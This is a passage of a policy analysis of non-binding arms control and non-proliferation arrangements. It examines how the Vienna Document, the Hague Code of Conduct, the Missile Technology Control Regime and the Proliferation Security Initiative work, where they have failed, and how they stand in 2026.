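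Russia also relied heavily on the exemption for surprise exercises. On 26 February 2014, Vladimir Putin ordered a snap drill involving about 150,000 troops in western and central Russia, while Russian soldiers without insignia were preparing to take over Crimea. Under the normal rules, an exercise of that size would have needed more than a year's notice. Neighbours had almost no time to work out whether the drill was cover for an invasion.

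The other participants could not close these gaps without Russia's agreement, because the OSCE decides by consensus. Small changes were made in 2012 and 2013, including on visits to air bases, but the new edition due in 2016 never appeared. According to an online reference article, *Vienna Document*, Western negotiators wanted stronger rules in talks in 2016 and 2018, while Russia wanted to keep the existing ones. The PIR Center (2022), a Russian think tank, describes the two approaches as fundamentally different. The Soviet Union had wanted an agreement in 1986, but Russia had little incentive to let NATO see more of its army while relations were getting worse, and NATO had little to offer in return.

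### Ukraine's unanswered question

Inspections continued after the war in Ukraine began in 2014. By that October, 27 states had taken part in 19 inspections and other checks in Ukraine, and 11 states, including Ukraine, had taken part in five in Russia. These checks could not cover the parts of Ukraine outside the government's control, where outsiders most needed to know who was fighting.

Russia became less willing to discuss its forces. Its senior officials did not attend an OSCE seminar on military doctrine in February 2021. SHR Monitor's *2011 Vienna Document* described their absence as a historical first. That April, when Russia massed troops near Ukraine, Ukraine used the rule on unusual activity to call a meeting, which Russia did not attend.

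On 11 February 2022, Ukraine used the rule again and asked Russia to explain the forces around its borders. Russia did not answer within the 48 hours, according to the reference article *Vienna Document*. Russia then had a large force in Belarus for a joint exercise that was supposedly too small to trigger the rules, although NATO had expected about 30,000 Russian troops there. On 18 February, six days before Russia invaded, the American ambassador to the OSCE, Michael Carpenter, told the other participants that Russia probably had between 169,000 and 190,000 personnel in and near Ukraine.

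The Vienna Document helped other governments judge Russia's conduct. Russia could easily have answered the question about its troops if they had only been training, so its silence was evidence that they were not. Governments could also point to a specific rule that Russia had broken and a deadline it had missed. But satellites had already shown most of the build-up, and the remaining doubt in several European capitals was about whether Putin would order an invasion, which inspectors could not settle by counting tanks. Being caught also did Moscow little harm, since it was about to break far more important promises and accept far heavier penalties.

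The earlier inspections worked under easier conditions. In the late 1980s, both alliances wanted to avoid an accidental war, and a visit could show each side that the other's exercise was not preparation for an attack. Information is most useful to governments in that position because it resolves their doubts sooner. It can also expose a government that is cheating, but it gives that government no new reason to stop.

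### The Vienna Document in 2026

Fella and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that the Vienna Document was still formally in force but troubled in practice, and that the consensus rule had restricted major updates. Russia's refusal of inspections does not stop other states from inspecting each other, but those inspections are less useful because few feared a surprise attack from countries such as Portugal.

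The prospects for repair look poor. On 6 December 2026, Yulia Zhdanova, head of the Russian delegation to the Vienna talks on military security, responded to suggestions that the OSCE could verify compliance with new agreements by questioning whether it should have any part in a future arms control mechanism, according to Sputnik's *Russia Questions Whether OSCE Should Be Involved in Arms Control* (2026). By the three tests of durability, the commitment is hollow between Russia and the West. It still formally exists, but Russia no longer observes its central rules and the participants have not replaced the text for 15 years.

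A treaty might not have done better, judging by two legally binding agreements that dealt with many of the same matters. Under the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, states destroyed more than 50,000 pieces of heavy equipment, but Russia left in 2023 and NATO's members then suspended the treaty. Under the Open Skies Treaty, states flew surveillance aircraft over each other's territory, but the United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

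The Vienna Document has outlived both treaties partly because states could easily neglect it, so its survival does not show that the political form was stronger. A government that no longer wants to comply with a treaty has a reason to withdraw formally, because until it does, its noncompliance is illegal. If the commitment is only political, the government can simply stop responding. Fry notes that the Final Act did not specify how a state could give notice of withdrawal.

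### Reporting without inspection in the Hague Code of Conduct

Some political commitments rely on reports alone. In November 2002, 93 states adopted the Hague Code of Conduct against Ballistic Missile Proliferation. They promised to restrain the development and spread of ballistic missiles that can carry weapons of mass destruction. They also promised to declare their missile and space-launch policies and number of launches every year, and to announce each launch in advance. A launch notice gives the rocket's general class, the launch period, the launch area and the planned direction. States may invite foreign observers to their launch sites, but nobody can demand an inspection.

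More than 140 states now subscribe to the Hague Code of Conduct, compared with 57 participants in the Vienna Document. Its undemanding rules attracted many states, most of which have no ballistic missiles or space rockets and can comply by reporting that they launched nothing. India joined in 2016, but China, Iran, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan have stayed out, and their launches are among those that matter most.

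Other governments can easily check launch notices without inspectors, because early-warning satellites detect a long-range missile launch within a minute or so. The notice also shows that the government planned a test and announced it beforehand, which satellites can't show. The yearly declarations are weaker because a state can describe its missile policy in a few vague sentences that nobody can prove wrong.

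Reciprocity mattered even for the modest commitment to give notice of launches under the Code. The United States did not send these notices in the Code's early years, and Russia suspended its own at the start of 2008. A state that reports while its rival does not gives up some information and gets none in return.

### Showing compliance without being asked

Inspection rights are hard to negotiate, and a host can later shut inspectors out. Demonstrative verification, as Patton and Podvig (2025) call it, needs less agreement because a state shows that it is complying before anyone demands it. The Vienna Document already encourages a mild form of this, in which states voluntarily host visits to places where military activity may be causing concern.

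The weakness of voluntary displays is that the host decides what to show. In January 2019, Russia invited foreign military attachés to see the launcher and canister of the disputed 9M729 missile. American officials stayed away and argued that a display on the ground could not show the missile's range. Their objection had merit, since visitors would see only the outside of the canister.

A demonstration is more convincing when it bears directly on the disputed fact and the visitors can choose where to go. It is easier to show that one named base holds no missiles than that a country has only 1,550 deployed warheads, because any extra warheads could be somewhere else. A government can also invite a rival repeatedly and at short notice, which makes it harder to hide evidence before a visit. If it later withdraws the invitation, other states also learn something, though perhaps not in time.

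In March 2014, Ukraine asked OSCE states to send unarmed military observers to see what was happening on its territory, including Crimea, and 30 states sent 56 people. Armed men turned them back at the checkpoints leading into the peninsula. The observers could report that Ukraine had agreed to let them in and that someone else was blocking access to Crimea. Russia annexed Crimea on 18 March, two days before the visit ended.

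## Export rules applied through national law

The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) is an export control regime, a group of supplier states that follow common guidelines and a common list of controlled goods. Each government applies these rules to its own companies through licensing laws that carry fines and prison terms, and no foreign inspector checks whether members comply. The MTCR has lasted almost 40 years without a treaty, although the United States, its leading founder, has been loosening the central rule by reinterpreting it.

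### The 300-kilometre line

The United States, Britain, France, Italy and West Germany began secret talks on missile exports in 1983. Canada and Japan joined later, and on 16 April 1987 the seven governments, known as the G7, announced the Missile Technology Control Regime. According to *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)*, a reference page from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit, they wanted to control nuclear-capable missiles, which they defined as missiles that could carry at least 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometres. The weight was roughly that of a crude nuclear warhead, and the distance was enough to matter in a small region. They later extended the rules to missiles for chemical and biological weapons.

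The shared list of controlled goods, called the annex, has two categories:

| | Category I | Category II |
|---|---|---|
| Goods | Complete rockets and drones that reach the 500 kg and 300 km line, cruise missiles included; their main subsystems, such as rocket stages and guidance sets; factories for making them | Other rockets and drones with a range of at least 300 km; parts, materials and machines that have civilian uses too |
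| Rule | Strong presumption of denial; no sale of factories at all | Case-by-case decision |

Under a strong presumption of denial, officials refuse sales by default and approve them only on "rare occasions". The buyer's government must then give a binding undertaking not to pass on the goods, or copies of them, without the seller's consent. The seller's government takes responsibility for making sure that the buyer uses the goods only as stated.

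A seller could try to evade the range threshold by quoting a missile's range with a heavy warhead. China's M-11 flew about 280 kilometres with a warhead of some 800 kilograms, and would have flown further with a lighter one. The MTCR's *Equipment, Software and Technology Annex* (2024) therefore covers the trade-off between range and payload, and officials judge a missile by the range it could reach with a 500-kilogram payload.

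Missile makers have kept their designs just below the Missile Technology Control Regime's 300-kilometre range threshold, much as the West German army planned exercises just below the Stockholm threshold. Russia's export version of the Iskander has a declared range of 280 kilometres. The BrahMos, a cruise missile that Russia developed with India, had a declared range of 290 kilometres until India joined the regime in 2016. The two countries then began to extend its range.

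### One export application

Suppose a German company wants to sell a filament-winding machine, which wraps carbon fibre around a mould, to a manufacturer in a country outside the MTCR. The buyer says it will use the machine to make gas tanks, but the machine could also make rocket motor casings.

The company first checks the machine against the European Union's list of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. The EU copies the MTCR annex into this list. A winding machine that coordinates movement along three or more axes is a Category II item, so the company needs a licence. It applies to the German export control office and encloses the machine's specifications, the contract and the buyer's statement of what the machine is for.

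The guidelines list six factors for officials to consider, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025), a briefing for the US Congress. The first three are the general danger of weapons proliferation, the recipient country's missile and space programmes, and how much the machine could contribute to a delivery system. The others are the stated use, any relevant international agreements, and the risk of terrorists getting hold of the machine. If the machine could contribute to a delivery system for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, the buyer's government must itself promise that nobody will modify, copy or resell it without German consent.

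Suppose that German intelligence links the buyer to a missile programme. If officials judge that the machine is intended for delivering weapons of mass destruction, the strong presumption of denial applies even to a Category II item. They refuse the licence and tell the other members, called partners, through a protected database. The MTCR has no secretariat, so the French foreign ministry runs the database as the regime's point of contact.

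If the buyer then approaches an Italian supplier, officials in Rome can see that Germany refused. NTI says the purpose of sharing refusals is to ensure that nobody gains a commercial advantage. The German company is more likely to accept its loss if a competitor is unlikely to get the order. Italy still makes its own decision and can approve the sale.

The buyer might also ask for a simpler machine that isn't on the list. Partners' "catch-all" controls cover this case. An exporter needs a licence for an unlisted item if the government tells it that the item may be meant for delivering nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Crossroads* (Brockmann, Bromley and Héau, 2022), a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), found that some governments use catch-all controls widely, and others only when they already intend to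 block a sale.

### Where the promise becomes law

National law makes the MTCR guidelines enforceable against companies, but the government that applies them remains bound only politically. If the German company shipped the machine after the refusal, it would be committing a crime, even though the MTCR itself has no legal force. The German government, however, would not break the law merely by licensing a sale that the guidelines would rule out. The guidelines leave every decision to "the sole and sovereign judgement" of the exporting government.

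In the United States, Congress has written the annex into statute. The Arms Export Control Act requires the secretary of state to keep a list of every annex item that the separate dual-use rules do not cover. A person who wilfully breaks the dual-use rules can go to prison for up to 20 years.

Each change to the annex must go through national rule-making. The partners revised it in October 2016, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (2017) added the changes to American dual-use rules on 7 July 2017, almost nine months later. This delay is a weakness when technology moves quickly, but the same process makes the rules more durable. If the partners stopped meeting, customs officers would go on enforcing the last version until their governments repealed it.

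Many states outside the MTCR also apply its annex through national law. In 2004 the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which legally obliges all states to have effective export controls but does not give them a list of goods. Many governments copied the EU's list, which includes the MTCR annex. Brockmann and colleagues name Malaysia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates among the non-members that already apply the guidelines.

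### Meetings and membership

The partners take all formal decisions by consensus, usually at a plenary held once a year. Technical experts, many of them aerospace engineers, meet to draft changes to the annex. Licensing and customs officials compare cases, including prosecutions, at a separate meeting. At a third meeting, governments brief each other on missile programmes that worry them, sometimes using highly classified intelligence. Each plenary depends on a volunteer host, and the partners held no plenary in 2010 or 2018.

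Membership grew quickly after the partners learned in the late 1980s how much Western technology had gone into Condor II, an Argentine missile. Russia and South Africa joined in 1995, and Bulgaria became the 34th partner in 2004. Only India has joined since. Russia has blocked applicants that belong to the EU or NATO, including at least nine EU members, and Türkiye has blocked Cyprus. Italy delayed India's admission because India had arrested two Italian marines. These disputes had little to do with missiles. Even so, eight of the 13 countries that exported new missiles with a range above 280 kilometres between 1987 and 2021 are now partners.

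Since 2014, a state has also been able to become an official adherent without anyone's consent, by declaring that it will follow the guidelines and all later changes to them. NTI lists only Cyprus, Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia as adherents. Brockmann and colleagues suggest that governments see the status as second-class membership, since adherents get technical briefings but no vote and no access to the shared intelligence.

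### China and American sanctions

In 1988 China sold Saudi Arabia several dozen DF-3 missiles with a range of about 3,000 kilometres, which showed that the MTCR did not bind suppliers outside it. In 1990 Congress passed a law that punished foreign companies for trading in goods on the MTCR annex. The president had to bar offenders from related American exports and government contracts for at least two years, with heavier penalties for Category I goods. The law generally exempted sales properly licensed by a government that followed the MTCR. A country could therefore protect its companies by joining the regime or reaching an understanding with Washington.

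The United States sanctioned Chinese companies under the law in 1991 over M-11 missile technology for Pakistan. China agreed in 1992 to follow the guidelines, and Washington lifted the sanctions. Washington imposed new sanctions in 1993, again over the M-11. In 1994, China agreed that missiles should be judged by their inherent capability rather than their advertised range. After further accusations, China promised in 2000 to publish an export control list, which it did in 2002.

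China strengthened its promises each time it wanted sanctions lifted, which suggests that the sanctions worked better than the example set by the partners in the Missile Technology Control Regime. But the sanctions worked slowly, and Pakistan still received M-11 missiles. China's commitment has also remained partial. Its 1992 pledge covered the regime's original guidelines but not the later revisions, and it has never formally declared itself an adherent. It applied for full membership in 2004, but the United States and others objected that its export controls were too weak.

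Since then China has built a large export control system. On 19 October 2026 it revised its licensing rules for certain drones, drone engines and autopilots, and its commerce ministry cited non-proliferation among the reasons, according to Xinhua's *China optimizes, adjusts export control measures for some drone-related items* (2026). Chinese law therefore now imposes some of the controls set out in the MTCR, but China writes its own control list and can change it for its own reasons. Mark Bromley and Giovanna Maletta of SIPRI pointed out in June 2026 that China's controls go far beyond the lists agreed in the regimes and that Beijing has used them to retaliate in trade disputes.

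### Programmes that stopped and programmes that went ahead

Argentina cancelled Condor II in the early 1990s, and South Africa gave up its large rockets in 1993, before it joined the MTCR. Both cases look like partial successes for the MTCR, because export controls made the missiles slower and more expensive to build. Each government also had other reasons to stop. Argentina was short of money and had lost its Egyptian and Iraqi backers, and its new president, Carlos Menem, wanted good relations with Washington. South Africa was dismantling its nuclear weapons at the same time, so it had less use for missiles to carry them.

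The effect of export controls is easier to isolate when they blocked a single transfer. In 1991 a Russian company agreed to sell India rocket engines that burn liquid hydrogen, along with the technology to make them. The United States imposed sanctions on the seller and on India's space agency in 1992, and in 1993 Russia agreed to deliver engines without the manufacturing technology. India did not successfully launch a satellite using its own hydrogen engine until January 2014. The denial probably delayed India by years, although Indian engineers might have struggled even with Russian help. It did little to hold back India's nuclear missiles, which use different engines.

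The guidelines' influence is also hard to separate from American power in this case, since Russia was not yet a partner and gave way under the threat of losing space contracts. Brockmann and colleagues reach a similar view of why China and India came to accept export controls. Both had come to see them as more legitimate, but China had also been under sanctions, and India wanted better access to technology and a stronger case for joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which controls nuclear exports.

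The MTCR did least against governments that could buy from countries outside it. North Korea built its missiles from Soviet Scuds that it got from Egypt, and then sold its own. Pakistan's Ghauri and Iran's Shahab-3 both derive from North Korea's Nodong, which flies about 1,000 kilometres or more. This makes it hard to accept NTI's view that, apart from American sales to Britain, the Saudi purchase of 1988 was the only transfer of missiles with a range above 600 kilometres. The Congressional Research Service says the MTCR's standards are "widely regarded as effective", which is fair if it means that they raised costs and caused delays.

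Cruise missiles and drones have spread more easily, partly because makers can use ordinary aircraft engines and satellite navigation. Partners have also sold them. In the late 1990s Britain and France agreed to supply the United Arab Emirates with the Black Shaheen, a cruise missile that American officials thought was in Category I. Many newer drones carry less than the 500-kilogram threshold. Iran's Shahed-136 can carry about 50 kilograms of explosive for well over 1,000 kilometres. That payload is too small for a crude nuclear warhead, but the drone has been very effective against Ukrainian power stations.

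### Consensus with Russia inside

Russia held the MTCR chair when it invaded Ukraine, another partner, in February 2022. The partners cancelled their spring policy meeting, and many refused to join the Russian chair's visits to non-members. By then, Western governments were banning exports to Russia of everything on a control list that Russia had helped to write.

The technical work continued. Delegates told Brockmann and colleagues that the war had affected the experts much less than the diplomats, and the October 2022 plenary in Montreux adopted some changes to the annex. The most recent plenary in NTI's chronology was in Rio de Janeiro in October 2023, under a Brazilian chair. In spring 2024 the partners published a new 82-page version of the annex, changing only one technical note, on iron alloys. NTI has no later entries and stopped updating the page in April 2026, so the gap does not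 show that the partners stopped meeting.

SIPRI's *Dual-use and arms trade controls*, a yearbook chapter covering 2025, found that the four main export control regimes, including the MTCR, still made "incremental updates" to their lists. Bromley and Maletta were more pessimistic in June 2026, writing that Russia was using its position to veto new items in the three regimes to which it belongs. Russia is not responsible for every stalled proposal, however. Several delegates told Brockmann and colleagues that most proposals had failed for a variety of reasons, and new technologies often lack the agreed technical standards that a list entry needs.

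The Wassenaar Arrangement is the export control regime for conventional arms and dual-use goods. After Russia used its veto there to block controls on items such as quantum computers, a growing number of states adopted the draft controls in their own law. Missile suppliers could do the same. Their rules would be up to date but would apply only in the countries that adopted them.

Russia's own conduct is a more basic problem. It has fired Iranian-designed drones and North Korean ballistic missiles at Ukraine, and the SIPRI chapter refers to clear evidence of banned North Korean exports to Russia. The MTCR guidelines cover only what partners export, so these purchases do not breach them. But the purchases give North Korea money and battlefield experience, which is contrary to the regime's purpose.

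### American reinterpretation

The strain from the American side began over drones. In 2017 the United States proposed that the partners relax the rules for slower ones. It revised the proposal several times to meet objections but never got consensus, mainly because Russia opposed it. So on 24 July 2020 the first Trump administration announced that it would treat some Category I drones that fly no faster than 800 kilometres an hour as Category II. This removed the strong presumption of denial for those drones without changing the text of the guidelines. The speed limit left most cruise missiles under the old rule.

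The Biden administration kept this policy, then went further on 3 January 2025, when President Biden issued a memorandum allowing more flexible, case-by-case review of certain Category I missiles, drones and space rockets for partners with strong export controls, according to Mondaq's *Biden Administration Updates Policy Guidance*. The memorandum excluded complete factories. On 15 September 2025, during Trump's second term, the State Department said it would review drone exports much as it reviews exports of crewed fighter aircraft.

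Supporters of these changes argue that American restraint no longer keeps large drones off the market. China sells them, including to customers that Washington turned away. In the repeated game, restraint is worth less to a supplier if an outsider takes the sale anyway. The comparison with fighters is also reasonable, because the MTCR has never covered crewed aircraft, although a modern fighter can carry a nuclear bomb further and faster than most drones can. Reports by the research organisation RAND in 2014 and 2018 played down the risk that buyers would turn drones into cruise missiles. Allies also want long-range weapons to deter China. Australia is buying Tomahawk cruise missiles, which are well over the Category I threshold, and few people think it will put nuclear warheads on them.

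Opponents worry less about any particular sale than about what other suppliers will do. If the United States can decide alone that a slow drone is not a Category I item, another partner can decide the same about a ballistic missile with a conventional warhead. Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in February 2018 that relaxing the rules for drones could legitimise relaxing them later for conventionally armed missiles. Seven years later the Biden memorandum covered some missiles, so his warning partly came true, though the United States acted alone and only for selected partners.

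The guidelines already allowed Category I sales on rare occasions, and the United States had sold Category I drones to Britain, France, Germany and Italy. It could have kept justifying exceptions one at a time. A general policy is quicker and more predictable for manufacturers, but under it officials no longer have to explain why a given buyer deserves an exception, which was most of what the strong presumption of denial required.

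The consensus rule contributed to this outcome. Russia could use it to block changes to the text of the guidelines, but not to make the United States keep applying the text as before. A formal amendment would at least have given all 35 partners the same new rule, with an agreed way of measuring a drone's speed. Instead, one major supplier reads the old rule differently from the rest.

Other governments have reacted mildly. Brockmann and colleagues found some criticism of the 2020 decision in Congress but little abroad, and no partner seems to have publicly challenged the American plan to supply Australia with Tomahawks. This may mean the partners agree with Washington, or that some would like the same freedom. It is too early to tell which, because governments rarely publish their licensing decisions and the partners' discussions are confidential. Outsiders may not learn that another supplier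 has copied the American approach until the weapons arrive.

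## Working with and without a secretariat

The Missile Technology Control Regime can operate with a French point of contact instead of a secretariat partly because its partners ask little of it. A secretariat's staff can do more, such as remembering what earlier officials agreed and why, scheduling meetings and finding hosts for them, and collecting reports and noticing which ones are missing. They can also help governments that have only one or two people working on the subject, and speak publicly for the commitment as a whole. Without a secretariat, these jobs go undone unless a participating government does them.

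The Proliferation Security Initiative (PSI) is a good test of working without a secretariat because its founders wanted no permanent staff. Its participants promise to help stop shipments of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, the missiles that carry them, and the materials for making either. The PSI deals with goods that have already left the seller's country, whereas export controls stop them before they leave. It has no treaty, no headquarters, no budget of its own, and no body that approves operations or checks compliance (Durkalec, *The Proliferation Security Initiative*, 2012).

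### From the *So San* to the Interdiction Principles

In December 2002 the Spanish navy stopped the *So San*, a North Korean-owned freighter, at the request of the United States. The ship was registered in Cambodia but flew no flag, which gave the Spanish a reason to board it. They found 15 Scud missiles, with warheads and fuel, under bags of cement. Yemen had bought the missiles legally and nobody had a legal right to seize them, so the ship delivered them. In *The Proliferation Security Initiative*, Dunne (2013), a former head of counter-proliferation policy at British customs, finds even the search hard to justify, because sailors don't need to look in a ship's hold to find out its nationality.

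George W. Bush announced the PSI in Krakow on 31 May 2003. On 4 September, the 11 founding states agreed on a Statement of Interdiction Principles. They promised to stop shipments to and from "states and non-state actors of proliferation concern", to exchange information quickly and keep it secret, and to strengthen their own laws and international law. They also promised specific actions, such as searching suspicious ships under their own flags, seriously considering other states' requests to search those ships, and inspecting suspicious cargo in their ports.

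Under the Principles, a state commits itself only to what it is "able and willing" to do within the law, so they created no new power to seize cargo. If the *So San* had sailed again in 2004, the missiles would still have reached Yemen. The law changed only in 2006, when the UN Security Council began to restrict North Korea's weapons trade.

Endorsing the Principles takes little more than a public statement, and the number of endorsing states rose from 50 in October 2003 to 91 in May 2008 and 102 in April 2013. A smaller Operational Experts Group, which has had 21 members since 2010, plans exercises and discusses real cases. Its consensus decisions cover only matters such as its own membership and the date of its next meeting, and each government decides for itself whether to stop a ship.

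Exercises are the most visible part of the PSI. Participants had held 49 multinational exercises by March 2012, and the United States led 17 of them. One of the largest, off Singapore in 2009, involved more than 2,000 personnel from 19 countries, according to the Nautilus Institute (2011).

The United States also signed ship-boarding agreements with 11 states between 2004 and 2010, most of which run large shipping registers open to foreign owners. Unlike the Principles, these agreements are legally binding. They set out how one side can ask to search a ship flying the other's flag, and what happens if no answer comes. The asking state may assume consent after two hours for ships from Panama or Antigua and Barbuda, and after four hours for ships from the Marshall Islands. According to Durkalec, four of the 11 states, the Bahamas, Liberia, the Marshall Islands and Panama, accounted for 45 percent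 of the world's commercial fleet by carrying capacity.

### One interdiction at sea

Suppose a German company has exported centrifuge parts under a false description. The parts are in a container on a Greek-owned ship registered in Panama. The ship is in the Mediterranean, outside any state's territorial waters, and its next stop is the country that wants the parts. American intelligence learns about the cargo.

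| Step | What happens | Whose authority |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Warning | American officials tell Panama, Italy and the ship's owner what they suspect | American rules on sharing intelligence, which give no power over the ship |
| 2. Consent | The United States asks Panama for permission to board, and may assume it after two hours without an answer | Panama's jurisdiction over its ships, as set out in the boarding agreement |
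| 3. Boarding | American sailors check the ship's papers and any cargo they can reach | Panama's, lent to the United States |
| 4. Diversion | The owner agrees to send the ship to an Italian port, and Italy agrees to receive it | The owner's control of the ship and Italy's control of its ports |
| 5. Search | Italian customs officers unload the container, open it and detain the parts | Italian customs law |
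| 6. Prosecution | Italy returns the parts, and German prosecutors investigate the exporter | German export control law |

The PSI provides none of this authority, but it can help the four governments prepare. Their officials may know whom to call and may have discovered during an exercise that one country's customs law has a gap.

In practice the Americans might skip the third step. Sailors can hardly open a container in the middle of a stack at sea, and the ship's papers are unlikely to list the cargo honestly. Dunne thinks a voluntary diversion is nearly always better and says interdictions in international waters are extremely rare. Most take place in port, where customs officers have stronger powers and more time.

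The operation could fail at several points. If the ship flew the flag of the country buying the parts, that country would refuse consent, and the owner might refuse to divert. Few flag states can legally order a diversion. In some countries the customs service must pay the costs if the cargo turns out innocent, so officers hesitate to act on a tip. Other customs services will act only on evidence of an offence, which foreign intelligence agencies may be unwilling to share.

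### Who does a secretariat's work

The host government chairs each experts' meeting and usually publishes a short statement afterwards. Hosts follow no fixed order. Durkalec reports that the United States or another member would usually approach a state that had not hosted for a long time. Williams (2013) found in *Proliferation Security Initiative* that the experts had met three to five times a year under Bush but only once or twice a year from 2009, and that exercises and other activities had fallen by about half. Durkalec suggests that members had become reluctant to host.

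In April 2009, Barack Obama called for turning the PSI and similar efforts into "durable international institutions". Some participants were surprised, since the previous administration had said the PSI succeeded because it was not an institution. American officials explained that they did not want a secretariat. Instead, the United States became the PSI's "Focal Point" that May, to keep track of decisions, schedules and information. It hoped other members would eventually take a turn. Four years later, Dunne found little evidence that the new role had changed anything.

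Other governments also did some of a secretariat's work. New Zealand published a handbook in 2007 on how a government should organise its response to a suspicious shipment. Germany opened a public website for the PSI in early 2013, almost ten years after the initiative began. Until then, anyone who wanted the PSI's records had to search several foreign ministries' websites. The American site had the largest collection, but little from after 2006 except American press releases.

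Small participants probably lose most from this arrangement. A state with a busy port and a small customs service needs help with laws, training and equipment, and the expert-group member that offers it usually pays. The GAO, which audits the US government for Congress, found that more than 70 participants outside the group had little involvement in efforts to improve cooperation (*GAO Report Calls for Revamped PSI*, Arms Control Today, 2008). Only six of the 36 exercises held in the first five years involved these states.

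In 2011 the United States asked the expert group to pool training materials and other tools for all participants. Most members came to the meetings, but few contributed anything. A secretariat could have kept asking the rest, though it could not have forced them to contribute.

Neglect is a greater danger to the PSI than cheating. Participants are not rivals giving up weapons, so a government that does less than it promised saves some money and trouble but gains no military advantage. The other participants may not notice. Williams warns that, without institutions to sustain it, the PSI is "vulnerable to gradual deterioration".

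### What the initiative can take credit for

The best-known success that officials claimed for the PSI is the interception of the *BBC China*, a German-owned ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya in October 2003. The parts came from the smuggling network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan. American, British, German and Italian officials worked together, the owners agreed to divert the ship to Italy, and the authorities there unloaded the cargo. In December Libya announced that it was giving up its nuclear weapons programme, which made the seizure look more important.

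American officials first called the diversion a PSI success, but later statements contradicted them. The four governments had all helped found the PSI, and they stopped the ship in the way the Principles recommend. But they had agreed on the Principles only a month earlier, and American and British intelligence had been tracking the Khan network for years. The diversion also depended on the owners' consent. The four allies would very likely have managed it without the PSI, so the PSI deserves little of the credit.

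The PSI has a better claim in the case of the *M/V Light*. In May 2011 an American destroyer intercepted this ship, which was sailing from North Korea towards Myanmar. Washington suspected it of carrying missile technology. The *Light* was registered in Belize, one of the 11 states with a boarding agreement, and Belize gave permission for a search. The North Korean crew refused several times to let the Americans aboard. The Americans kept following the ship without using force, and after a few days it turned back to North Korea.

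The boarding agreement probably helped Washington get Belize's consent quickly. However, Washington was also putting diplomatic pressure on Myanmar, and the Security Council had already banned North Korean arms exports. Nobody outside North Korea saw the cargo, so it is not certain that the ship was carrying banned arms.

These two cases are unusual because they are public. Governments keep most interdictions secret to protect their intelligence sources. Usually only the states directly involved know about one, and the other members of the expert group may never hear of it. Participants also haven't agreed on what counts as a PSI interdiction. In 2008, American officials gave examples ranging from missile test equipment stopped on its way to Syria to a refused export licence. Arms Control Today pointed out that agencies were already doing such work before 2003 under existing laws.

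David Asher, a former Bush administration official, said that there had been more interdictions under Obama than in the PSI's early years. If he was right, the number of meetings is a poor guide to results, but his claim is impossible to check. The GAO complained that American agencies had not set measures of the PSI's effectiveness. The agencies also had no separate PSI budget, and the State Department saw no need for one because it regarded the PSI as part of ordinary diplomatic, military and police work.

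That explanation is reasonable, but it leaves the PSI's contribution almost impossible to isolate. The Nautilus Institute estimates that the attention to interdiction has probably held back some of the trade in weapons materials, or at least made smugglers change their methods, and this seems about right. A secretariat might have kept a confidential register of cases, but only if governments had been willing to report them.

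### Legality and missing states

Critics have accused the PSI of stretching or breaking international law, especially the right of innocent passage. Under this right, foreign ships may cross a state's territorial waters, which extend up to 12 nautical miles from its coast, as long as they do not threaten its peace, good order or security. China, India and Pakistan have worried that participants would violate this right. Indonesia and Malaysia have worried about their sovereignty over the Strait of Malacca.

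Dunne replies that the Principles limit participants to actions consistent with international law, and that UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan publicly praised the PSI in 2005. This answers the charge that the PSI licenses illegal searches, but it doesn't settle what the law permits. Some states think a coastal state can pass laws allowing it to stop weapons shipments in its territorial waters, while most think it cannot board a ship in innocent passage. Participants have never published a common interpretation. Durkalec notes that the ambiguity may deter smugglers and lets states with different views take part, but also gives outsiders a reason to be suspicious.

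The Security Council has reduced the problem in the cases of North Korea and Iran by authorising states to seize banned cargo in their own territory. To search a ship on the high seas, they still need the flag state's consent. Under a 2009 resolution, if the flag state refuses a search of a ship suspected of carrying banned North Korean cargo, it is supposed to send the ship to a port. If it does not, the state that asked to search the ship can only report the refusal.

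PSI participants have been slow to adopt their strongest legal tool, a 2005 protocol to a treaty on safety at sea. The protocol makes it a crime to transport materials for weapons of mass destruction and provides rules for boarding ships with the flag state's consent. PSI states had helped to negotiate it and had promised to strengthen international law, but by April 2012 only three members of the expert group had joined it.

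Critics also accuse the PSI of double standards. Participants never defined a state "of proliferation concern", so they can stop one buyer's missile parts and ignore another's. Supporters reply that a fixed list would go out of date and that governments need to judge each shipment separately. But this flexibility helps the states with the most intelligence and ships, above all the United States.

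Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Indonesia, Malaysia, Pakistan and South Africa were outside the PSI in 2012. China had six of the world's ten busiest ports. The Arms Control Association's *Proliferation Security Initiative* adds that China and Pakistan have supplied technology for other countries' weapons or missile programmes.

Supporters answer that a state can cooperate without endorsing the Principles. In August 2008, at the United States' request, India reportedly refused to let a North Korean plane bound for Iran cross its airspace. China has worked with the United States on some cases. These examples make the missing states seem less of a problem, but endorsement also seems less important as a result. If India will block a flight without joining, American diplomacy may be responsible for most of the cooperation.

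### Activity from 2023 to 2026

The PSI has been fairly active in recent years. Participants held a high-level meeting in South Korea in 2023 for its twentieth anniversary. From 2 to 4 December 2025, experts from 26 countries took part in Pacific Shield, an exercise in Japan. Australian, Japanese, South Korean and American forces practised at sea, while Japanese customs officers and police rehearsed a search in port. A discussion exercise covered newer concerns, including smugglers' use of cryptocurrency. The *APER Joint Statement* (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) put the number of endorsing states at 116.

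The exercise was part of an Asia-Pacific rotation in which six countries take turns as host. They held one every year from 2014 to 2025 except 2020, the first year of the pandemic. New Zealand announced that it would host the 2026 exercise, which would complete a second turn for each of the six. The countries have thus kept up a regular schedule without any international staff. However, the hosts are fairly rich and have capable navies and customs services, and the same method might not work in a region with fewer such countries.

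Elsewhere, much still depends on the United States. It held a meeting with Norway in Oslo from 9 to 11 June 2026 for more than 60 officials from 13 countries, including Ukraine, according to INSS's *NDU Facilitates Counterproliferation Tabletop Exercise During Nordic-Baltic PSI Engagement in Norway* (2026). An American military university ran the discussion exercise, and the officials also considered what to do with dangerous cargo after seizing it. The number of states endorsing the PSI was still 116.

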